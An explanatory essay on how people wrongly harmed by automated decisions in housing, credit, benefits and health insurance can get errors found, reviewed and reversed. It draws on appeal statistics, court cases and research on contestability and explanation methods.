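# Redress for people harmed by AI decisions: finding, investigating and reversing errors after deployment

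## What is redress, and in what ways can an AI decision be wrong?

Redress for a wrong AI decision means reversing it, repaying what the person lost, compensating them for other harm, apologising, and changing the system so that the error stops. An AI decision is a decision about a person that an automated system makes or materially shapes. Governments, lenders, employers, landlords and insurers use such systems to sort applicants, set benefits, flag fraud and approve medical care. These systems make mistakes whether they learn patterns from past data or apply rules that programmers wrote.

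In 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. The management company screened applicants with a scoring product from SafeRent Solutions. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), Louis scored 324, the company wanted at least 443, and SafeRent's 11-page report did not explain how the score was calculated. She had a low credit score and some card debt, but she also had a housing voucher, a government subsidy that guaranteed the landlord part of the rent. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, quotes the management company's reply: "We do not accept appeals". The company added that it could not override the screening result. Louis ended up in an apartment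 that cost $200 more in a less desirable area.

SafeRent was the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies a system. The management company was the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. Louis was the affected person, the one the decision was about, though she never used the software. By sending her references, she was attempting contestation, which means arguing that a past decision was wrong and should change. Paying down her cards and applying again in a year, as a debt adviser might have suggested, would have been recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by whether the first decision is presumed correct, as in recourse, or possibly wrong, as in contestation. Huang and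 Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that contestation is adversarial, because an organisation that helps someone find its error may lose trust or face a liability claim. Recourse advice carries no such risk for the deployer, but it does not correct the error when the system has misjudged someone.

Louis and another tenant sued SafeRent, which settled in 2024 without admitting fault, so no court decided whether her score was wrong. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a case where the error is clear. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, qualified for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state refused her in 2025 because of an IT error in its benefits system, and she pushed back for months before it reversed the refusal.

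### Kinds of error and what corrects them

The simplest errors are in the data on file or the calculations made from it. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Aisha, whose bank automatically rejects her mortgage application because her debts look too high for her income. Someone may have mistyped a figure, the bank may hold an old one, or the software may use the wrong formula for the ratio. The bank can correct the error and run the application again without understanding the model. Huang and Grote think the surest way to catch such errors is to show applicants the data on file and ask whether it is right. Correcting the data does not by itself help people the system has already rejected. AppFolio, a US company that sells background reports on tenants, agreed to pay a $4.25 million fine in 2020 after qualified renters were denied homes because of inaccurate reports. The renters got nothing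 from the settlement, an omission that EPIC's *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020) criticises.

A model can also predict badly from accurate data. If it is generally unreliable, perhaps because conditions have changed since its training, the deployer has to retrain or withdraw it. Redress is harder when a model does well on average but is wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model rates a vegan patient as high-risk for chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the general pattern does not hold for him. Rebuilding the model would be excessive, but he needs a reviewer who will look at evidence the model never received and who has the authority to overrule it. Louis's rent record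 was evidence of this kind. Some of these mistakes are foreseeable as a group, even if the individuals affected can't be identified in advance. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off knows that some of them would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of cut-off as an ethical decision for which the lender must take responsibility.

Other systems predict the wrong thing, even if they predict it accurately. A forecast of what patients will cost is a poor guide to how ill they are, because people who struggle to get care run up smaller bills than their illness warrants. A school's past results are also a poor basis for grading one of its pupils. Correcting the inputs and rerunning the model doesn't fix this kind of error, because the model still predicts the wrong thing. The deployer has to change what the system predicts, or stop using it for that purpose, and then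 reassess the people it has already classified.

Even with good data and a sensible target, the rule a system applies may be unlawful. South Africa introduced automated vetting for its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) reports that the country's High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, and that the government has appealed. An official who rechecks a single refusal under an unlawful rule may well find that the software applied the rule correctly. Unless the deployer drops the rule, a court, regulator or legislature has to correct it, and every earlier decision under the rule then comes into question.

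Finally, a person may act on a bad output. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 disputes, including one from Detroit in which a faulty facial-recognition match led to a false accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and defended the technology. Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes true, but observe that blaming the operator also takes pressure off the system. To correct this kind of error, someone other than the official who relied on the output must review the case, and whatever led staff to trust the output must change. Huang and Grote note that an official may also misuse a good prediction, or use discretion to make up for a bad one.

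Different errors need different people to correct them. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) separates arguments over facts from arguments over norms, using the example of a loan. The applicant can argue that the bank has her debt ratio wrong, or that fair-lending principles should outweigh the bank's cut-off. A clerk can settle the dispute about the ratio, but the dispute about the cut-off needs someone with power over the bank's policy. An appeals desk that can only check data will tend to uphold unlawful and misdirected decisions, however carefully it works.

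The affected person often cannot tell which kind of error to allege. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet heise online's *Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request* reports that the data the firm disclosed about her indicated very good creditworthiness. She could not tell whether the fault was in the data, the model or the operator's threshold. An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the firm had not given an adequate explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an adequate explanation would contain more than five years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

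The decision to refuse Louis can also be described as wrong in several ways. Her lawyers said that the score ignored her voucher and relied too heavily on credit history, which are complaints about missing data and poor prediction. The legal claim, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, was that the scores had an unlawful disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, meaning that they disadvantaged those groups more, whether or not anyone intended it. The Fair Housing Act lets tenants sue for discrimination, but not merely because a score misjudged them.

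### Repetition and divided responsibility

Human officials also make most of these kinds of mistakes. But a caseworker who misreads a rule harms only the people on one caseload, and a colleague may read it correctly. Software applies the same misreading to everyone whose circumstances trigger it, with no second caseworker whose different result might raise a doubt. The class in the SafeRent lawsuit included more than 400 tenants in a single state. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports a similar worry among staff of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who say that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

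A fault that affects many people in the same way should leave a similar trace in each file, so a deployer that keeps good records can look for other cases once it understands one. But it may not choose to look. Pi and colleagues found institutions making exceptions for the individuals who sued while resisting any audit of the system behind the decisions. Their cases come from publicly visible disputes, so they don't show how common this is where nobody sues or calls a journalist.

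Companies can also shift responsibility more easily when an error is automated. The management company told Louis that the software alone had rejected her, although SafeRent's report indicated that the management company had set the 443 threshold. In court, SafeRent argued that it should not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. The judge did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, made much the same argument when applicants alleged that its tools were discriminatory. The court rejected the argument, but Pi and colleagues list the case as unresolved, with the alleged harm spread across thousands of applicants and many employers.

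A deployer can reverse its own decision and change its own threshold, but it usually cannot repair the model. The provider can repair the model but has no power to hand over the apartment. Full redress may therefore require both to act, even though the affected person may have dealt with only one of them.

### The stages of redress

One framework from research on AI harms divides the search for redress into four steps: initiating the process, choosing an avenue (such as the company's complaints desk, an ombudsman or a court), gathering evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. It describes the work from the claimant's side, and it ends when the claimant is satisfied or has nowhere left to appeal. Diakopoulos's idealised version, which runs from discovering a harm to adjudicating the argument, finishes at roughly the same point. Given that automated errors repeat, this is too early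 to stop. A fuller sequence has seven stages:

1. Notice: the affected person learns of the decision, of the automated system's part in it, and of how to challenge it.
2. Complaint: they reach a body that will accept the challenge.
3. Evidence: they, or someone acting for them, obtain the data, reasons and records that bear on whether the decision was wrong.
4. Review: a person with authority to change the decision reconsiders it.
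5. Reversal and repair: the deployer changes the decision and makes good the loss.
6. Search for others affected: the deployer or a watchdog goes back through past decisions for the same fault, in what is called a look-back review.
7. Correction of the system: the provider or deployer removes the fault.

Notice is a separate stage here because the four-step account includes it in "initiating", which leaves it to the affected person. A deployer can give notice far more easily than an applicant can discover a hidden score. Reversal and repair are separate from review because a person can win a challenge and still not receive the remedy. In Idaho, disabled residents challenged the formula that set their Medicaid budgets and obtained a settlement in 2017 requiring the state to replace it, but the state had still not fully done so by 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude from cases like this that enforcement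 is a separate stage that challengers should plan for.

Searching for others who were harmed helps people who never complained but may have an equally good claim. Correcting the system prevents new cases. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related argument about the later stages: reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and their rulings should lead visibly to remedies and policy changes.

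Real cases do not always follow this order. Someone may go back and try a different avenue after finding new evidence, and a company may repair its system before it pays anybody. The sequence still helps show where redress failed. Louis had notice, since the rejection email named the screening service. Her attempt failed at the complaint stage because the deployer had no complaint process, and she got further only through a federal lawsuit.

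### What a remedy can consist of

International human rights law recognises five forms of remedy, and all of them can apply to AI decisions:

- Restitution returns the person to their earlier position, as when UK exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and used teachers' assessments.
- Compensation pays for the damage, as with the Dutch government's €30,000 payments to families whom it had wrongly accused of benefits fraud.
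- Rehabilitation restores health, for example through counselling for someone whom a false accusation has made ill.
- Satisfaction acknowledges the wrong, as Google and Twitter did in public apologies for biased algorithms.
- Guarantees of non-repetition protect people in future, as when SafeRent agreed to stop scoring applicants with housing vouchers for five years.

The SafeRent settlement combined compensation totaling a little over $2.2 million with a guarantee of non-repetition. The company also agreed to have any new score independently validated. Louis got neither the apartment nor an admission that the refusal had been wrong. Restitution is probably most realistic when someone was refused money, because the deployer can pay it late with interest. An apartment goes to another tenant, and a missed university place may be gone for the year. In cases like these, the remedies still available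 depend largely on how quickly the earlier stages are completed.

### Before harm and after it

Much AI regulation tries to prevent errors. Lawyers call such measures *ex ante* and those that follow a harm *ex post*. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets data governance, human oversight and other requirements that a high-risk system must meet before it enters the EU market. High-risk systems are those in the categories with the strictest duties under the Act, including hiring, credit and benefits.

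Prevention spares people the harm and the months of argument, and the documentation it requires can later serve as evidence. But Huang and Grote point out that a check on whether a model is fit for use looks at its overall track record, and that the developers and decision makers have to show it is reliable. Contestation, by contrast, concerns a single decision, and the affected person has to find the error. A model that passes the general check can still be wrong about a particular person. If it is 95% accurate and makes 100,000 decisions, about 5,000 of them will be wrong, and the test that approved it cannot identify the people affected.

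## Why do so few wrong decisions ever get challenged?

Most of the 5,000 people in that example would probably never complain. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a paper in the sociology of law, helps explain why. It describes three steps that come before any dispute. Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Blaming means holding somebody else at fault for it and believing that something could be done. Claiming means telling whoever is at fault and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side rejects the claim, and a long enough delay can amount to a rejection.

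In an example from Felstiner and colleagues, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers began to see their breathing as a problem. A worker then had to hold his employer or the manufacturer responsible before he could claim anything. The researchers argue that most people drop out at these early stages, before any court or complaints desk has a record of them. They also suspect that help offered late in the process, such as waiving court fees, could widen inequality because it goes to people who have already got that far.

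Automation makes each step harder. A person refused a loan knows about the refusal but can't see that the bank's software used an old figure. Sometimes people don't even know that the system exists. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a quarter of US health insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and that only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. The EU AI Act requires that people be notified in some cases, but knowing that software took part in a decision isn't enough to tell whether the decision was wrong.

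Challenging a decision takes time and sometimes money, and many people reasonably decide that a small loss isn't worth the argument. Software can make it cheaper for an organisation to refuse people without making it easier for them to object. Mello and colleagues describe a fear that cheaper reviews will lead to more wrongful refusals by insurers.

### How many people appeal

The best counts come from US health insurance, because federal rules require many insurers to report their refusals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for those aged 65 and over. Nearly all of them require prior authorization for some services, meaning that the insurer must approve the care before the patient receives it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research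 organisation KFF, gives the newest full counts. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care that patients have already had, under plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Marketplace plans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions counted | Requests before treatment | In-network bills after treatment |
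| Denied in full or part | 4.1 million (7.7%) | About 85 million (19%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals overturned | 80.7% | About 34% |
| Share of all denials overturned on appeal | About 9% | About 0.1% |

The marketplace column overstates how many patients gave up on something they were owed. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as duplicate bills or missing information, for a quarter of these denials, and lack of medical necessity for only 5%. They later paid some of the denied bills under a new claim. Still, marketplace patients who lose an appeal to their insurer may be able to take certain kinds of claim to an independent reviewer, the final stage, and very few do. In 2024 they did so at least 5,881 times, or after about 4% of lost appeals.

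KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gathers the 2025 figures that the largest insurers posted on their websites under a new federal rule. These insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily show a fall from 80.7%. The rule doesn't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from these data what share of patients appealed.

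None of these counts separates the decisions that software made or shaped from the rest. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025) reports that patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that the companies used algorithms to deny care without human oversight. But Mello and colleagues consider concrete evidence on how well the tools work to be scarce, and some wrongful denials come from human reviewers or older rule-based software. The Medicare Advantage overturn rate was above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024, but that doesn't show whether algorithms were at fault. A bill before Congress would require these plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such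 as AI. For now, the figures are good evidence of how people respond to refusals in a heavily automated industry, but poor evidence about the automation itself.

### What would correct more errors

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. It tells 60% of them enough to suspect an error, 10% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The agency then corrects 480 of the 10,000 errors (10,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8), or 4.8%. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

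| | Told enough to suspect an error | Appeal | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6,000 | 600 | 480 |
| Perfect review | 6,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Everyone told enough | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Appeal rate doubled to 20% | 6,000 | 1,200 | 960 |

Perfect review would correct 120 more errors, and doubling the appeal rate would correct 480 more. The rates multiply, so the lowest one has the most room to improve. An agency that gave everyone enough information to appeal and never made a mistake on review would still correct only 1,000 of the 10,000 errors, because nine in ten people would not appeal.

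These numbers are invented, though a 10% appeal rate is close to the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage, which covers all denials, including correct ones. The example also assumes that the extra appellants win as often as the original ones. They may win less often if the people who had stayed away were those whose cases are harder to document. But only 120 of the 600 additional appellants, or one in five, would need to win to match what perfect review achieves. The rates also aren't really independent. People who think reviewers never change their minds don't bother to appeal, so better review might also bring in more appeals.

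More appeals also cost more to hear, especially since some will come from people the agency was right to refuse. The arithmetic doesn't show how much an agency should spend, but it suggests that an agency that spends its whole redress budget on better reviewers is spending it where there is the least to gain.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

When insurers reverse four in five of the denials that are appealed, it follows that four in five of all denials were wrong only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone refused. A doctor's office with limited time will probably pursue the cases it expects to win, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate. People who can't understand a refusal letter may give up on good cases, and the overturn rate doesn't count those errors.

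The Medicare Advantage counts are little help in estimating how many denials were wrong, because most were never appealed. Of the 4.1 million denials, insurers reversed about 380,000 on appeal and upheld about 90,000, which leaves about 3.6 million that nobody appealed. Assuming every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

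*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper about the removal of posts from online platforms, argues that the number of decisions reversed on appeal is still useful as a minimum count of wrong decisions. This holds however unrepresentative the appellants are, because the organisation has conceded each error. In the paper's example, a platform declares a limit of 3% errors, removes a million posts and then reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. That is 4.7%, so the platform has exceeded its limit. A total below 3% would not have shown that the platform had kept to its limit, because there could be more errors among the removals nobody appealed.

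The floor depends on the reversals being real admissions of error. Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals based on new evidence, since the first decision may have been right on what was then in the file. In their illustration the conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the reversals fall outside the definition. This matters a good deal in health insurance, where KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a required document. If half of the Medicare Advantage reversals were of that sort, the floor would drop from 9% of denials to under 5%. (The patient waited for treatment either way.)

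Overturn rates also vary with the appeals process. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid or marketplace plans. Federal inspectors have suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage plans a reason to review first appeals more carefully. So the gap between 67% and 43% may have little to do with which insurers make worse initial decisions.

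A change in the overturn rate over time is almost as hard to interpret. In New York, independent reviewers overturned 38% of the denials that reached them in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports. MHANYS's *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review* reports a total of 51,394 closed cases, with 46.7% overturned. The number of appeals also rose. If people had only become more willing to appeal, they might have brought weaker cases and the overturn rate might have fallen, so the rise in both looks more like a decline in the quality of the original decisions. But better-prepared appeals would produce the same pattern, and the researchers had no data on all the denials in the state.

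Estimating the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes the general approach, in which reviewers examine a set of cases more intensively and compare their roughly correct answers with the original decisions. The sample need not be large. If reviewers re-examined 400 randomly chosen denials from the 3.6 million and found 20% of them wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 16% and 24%, or roughly 600,000 to 900,000 people. The US Department of Labor already runs a Denied Claims Accuracy programme for refused unemployment benefits. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the programme has kept records since 2001 that can be used to compare quality checks with later appeals.

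If staff share a mistaken reading of the rules, they will approve the same wrong decisions again when they review a sample, however well the sample is drawn. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where checking a random 5–10% of draft opinions had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. Sampling also corrects only the cases in the sample, so when it exposes a fault, someone still has to search the rest.

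### Who appeals and who gives up

In 2025 the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, surveyed 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance. Its report, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, found that 21% of them, or someone in their family, had been denied recommended care in the past year. About half of those had challenged the denial. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted they had the right to make one, or didn't know whom to contact.

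Half is far more than the 11.5% and 0.3% in the insurers' counts. The survey covers a different group of people, and respondents probably remember the denials that mattered to them and forget a duplicate bill that the insurer rejected. They may also count phone calls as a challenge when the insurer would record no formal appeal. In an earlier KFF survey, from 2023, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

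Some people in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups gave up because their clinics threatened to send unpaid bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still deciding. One participant, Oscar, paid for lab tests that he thought his insurer should have covered, because he was busy and worried about his credit record. Another, Mary, stopped seeking care for the original problem, which remains unresolved. Of the people who had received a decision on a challenge to a prior authorization denial, nearly 80% had waited two weeks or more.

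Having a professional on one's side seems to help. Nathan, whose wife had cancer, asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers. The insurer agreed to pay for part of her genetic testing after her oncologist sent more information. People refused a benefit or an apartment usually have no one like the oncologist, who knows the rules and has a reason to argue. Mary Louis had two landlords willing to vouch for her, but she made no progress until she had lawyers.

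Some groups are also less likely to know they can appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, 58% of people on Medicare knew they could take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert, compared with 45% on Medicaid and 34% in marketplace plans. The insurers' appeal counts don't include appellants' income or ethnicity, so we can't tell from them whether poorer patients appeal less. A federal rule would have made Medicare Advantage plans analyse how prior authorization affects people with certain social risk factors, but the Trump administration said in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

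### Appeals written by AI

If the work of claiming deters people, software that drafts the claim ought to help. Claimable, a company that writes insurance appeals for 28 conditions, charges $50 a case and reports that about three in four users get their denial reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. It restricts its software to a curated set of medical studies, insurance law and earlier appeals to stop it from making things up. A nonprofit, Counterforce Health, offers a similar service for free. The three-in-four figure is weak evidence of the software's effect, because Medicare Advantage patients were already winning more often than that in 2024, and Claimable's customers are people who thought their case was worth paying $50 to appeal.

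There is little sign so far that these tools have raised the appeal rate in health insurance. Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.7% of denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, and the 2025 figures omit the rate. There is better evidence from the courts that AI leads people to bring claims. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. The share was almost flat before the release and has since climbed by about three percentage points a year. The paper does not claim that AI caused the rise, though the gradual acceleration is what one would expect as people discover a new tool. But in Social Security cases, where people challenge decisions about their benefits, the self-represented share fell by 2.31 points.

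Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI drafting in self-represented complaints from two areas, one of them civil rights. Since ChatGPT's release, about 14% of the complaints written without a court template have shown such signs, after allowing for false positives. These complaints cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest, and their win rate was no higher. They were also more likely to come from someone with no earlier case in the sample, which counts against the idea that habitual litigants are behind them. The higher dismissal rate burdens the courts, but nearly four in ten of the AI-style complaints were not dismissed, and some of those plaintiffs might otherwise never have filed.

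Many officials are more worried about the volume of claims. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand for government services across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. People there now contest costly refusals more often because it is easy, but there is no evidence that their chances of success have improved. In Brazil, people have made false claims for disability benefits using AI-generated medical certificates.

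Schmitz and colleagues looked only for surges that somebody had already attributed to AI, so their collection can't show how common the problem is or how much of it AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The researchers judge the strain to be moderate so far and find that most cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. In the benefits example above, doubling the appeals to 1,200 would still lead to more corrected errors than before unless the extra work pushed the reviewers' success rate below 40%. Overloaded reviewers might conceivably do that badly, particularly if they had to check whether every citation and certificate was real.

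How agencies respond to a surge in claims may matter more than the surge itself. The quickest ways to reduce the number of claims are to charge fees, limit how often a person can file, and require appointments in person. Governments had already added obstacles of this general kind in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but the measures most deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, whatever the merits of their claims. Structured forms and digital identity checks could control the volume with less of this harm, but large redesigns can take years, so an agency in the middle of a surge will probably charge a fee instead.

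## What does a person need to know to prove a decision wrong?

A person who challenges a decision has to give the reviewer a reason to change it. Mary Louis could point to 16 years of rent payments. The Austrian woman turned down by the mobile operator had only a disclosure that made her look creditworthy. Many researchers have hoped that software could help people like her by explaining how a model reached its output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed written submissions on the subject, including one from an Australian state's information commissioner, and reported that an explanation is a necessary step towards contesting a decision. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues likewise hold, in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), that contesting a decision without an explanation is arbitrary. But Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard explanation methods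 computer scientists have built can't justify overturning a decision, and that people need other kinds of evidence.

### Three versions of the same decision

Their argument starts with a yes-or-no fact that the decision maker cares about but can't observe. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and a school wants to know whether a student cheated. In the bank's case, let y = 1 if the applicant would repay and y = 0 if she would not. There are then three decisions to compare:

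- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The bank lends to everyone who would repay and to nobody else.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 (lend) if p(x) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Here x stands for the applicant's true features, such as her income and debts, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ (tau) is the cut-off that the bank has chosen.
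- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ is the data on file about her, which may contain mistakes, and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability.

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, as when the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), as when the bank refuses someone whose true features put her above its own cut-off. A decision can be wrong in the normative sense only. For example, if the cut-off is an 80% chance of repayment and 74 of every 100 people with certain features repay, the bank's rule is to refuse all 100. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct, but 74 are normatively wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which 74.

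The definitions are "normative" in a narrow sense, because they judge the bank only by its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints that an 80% cut-off is too cautious or that the model discriminates. They do so because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court, and an organisation committed to its own standards ought to concede when someone shows that it has failed to meet them.

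### What explanation methods can show

The paper examines three well-known methods. All three work by changing a model's inputs and recording how the output changes, so using them doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings.

A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different applicant who would have received the opposite decision, for example one who earned €200 more a month. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slight variations of the applicant's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features raise or lower the score for similar applicants. Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "high debts and a loan of more than three years", under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases.

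An applicant can compare these explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit cases, and it refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that the model would have approved a request for 38 more. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. It is hard to see why asking for more money should make a borrower safer, so the model has probably learned something false. (The researchers had let this model become too complex for its data. It was 68% accurate, when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

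But if two nearly identical applicants deserve the same answer and get different ones, the bank may have been wrong either to refuse the smaller loan or to approve the larger one. In the paper's artificial example, applicants have a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying. The cut-off is 0.5, so the bank should approve people above 0.5. The model's estimate instead rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The table, slightly adapted from the paper, gives the results.

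| Method | Applicant | What looks wrong | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.20, refused | Someone at 0.26 gets a loan | The loan at 0.26; the refusal at 0.20 is correct |
| LIME | x = 0.60, approved | The score falls as x rises | The estimates, such as 90% at x = 0.55; the decisions nearby are correct |
| Anchors | x = 0.55, approved | The model approves everyone from 0.25 to 0.75 | The loans below 0.50; the approval at 0.55 is correct |

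In each row, the explanation exposes a real fault in the model, but the applicant has received the right decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. When a counterfactual or an Anchors rule conflicts with a sound rule of thumb, the model makes a wrong decision in some case similar to the applicant's, provided certain technical conditions hold. A conflict with LIME establishes only that the model gives a wrong probability for some similar case. Most models have errors somewhere, so these conflicts are weak evidence that any one person's decision was wrong.

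An explanation may not show that a refusal is wrong. In another example from the German data, the refused applicant was a good credit risk. The Anchors rule for that refusal also covered ten people whom the researchers' rule of thumb would have approved, but the same conflict could have arisen if the refusal had been right.

Rules of thumb can also mislead. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract. Someone with a very high income may have irregular earnings and so be less likely to repay.

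### Evidence that can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can do more. An invented case shows how each works. Nadia's bank lends only when it estimates the probability of repayment at above 80%. It estimates hers at 74%, so it refuses her a loan.

**Wrong data.** Nadia earns €3,000 a month. Her file shows debt payments of €1,200 a month, or 40% of her income, but €300 of that is for a car loan she has already paid off. Her true ratio is 30%. With that figure the same model gives 83%, so the bank should have approved her. The bank can hardly object without casting doubt on its own model. To make this argument, Nadia needs to see her file and find out what the model would have produced from the correct figures. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. The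 error also has to be large enough to change the decision. If the corrected figure had produced 78%, the refusal would have stood.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Now suppose that the file is accurate. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The bank trains 100 such models, of which 35 approve Nadia and 65 refuse her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. So a model chosen at random had at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. In general:

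P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Models tend to reach different decisions about the applicant when her scores fall just above and just below the cut-off, or when her scores vary widely because the models have learned little about people like her.

This is weaker evidence than a mistake in the file. The smaller of two shares can't exceed 50%, so the formula can never show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right, and in Nadia's case most of the models agree with the bank. She can show that her refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which seems a good reason to review her case afresh but not to grant the loan without a review. The bound also assumes that the bank had no particular reason to prefer the model it used. Full agreement wouldn't prove the bank right either, because 100 models trained on the same flawed records may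 all make the same mistake.

**Neglected evidence.** Suppose, finally, that all 100 models refuse Nadia and that 74% is exactly right for someone with her recorded features. But she has also paid her rent on time for ten years, which the bank never asked about. One in five people with her features has such a record, and 90% of them repay, compared with 70% of the others (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%). With the rent record included, her probability is 90%, well above the cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that a decision maker who uses more information, and uses it perfectly, will on average make at most as many normatively wrong decisions as one who uses less. Nobody can observe today whether Nadia will repay, so evidence of this kind is usually the closest she can get to showing that the refusal was normatively wrong.

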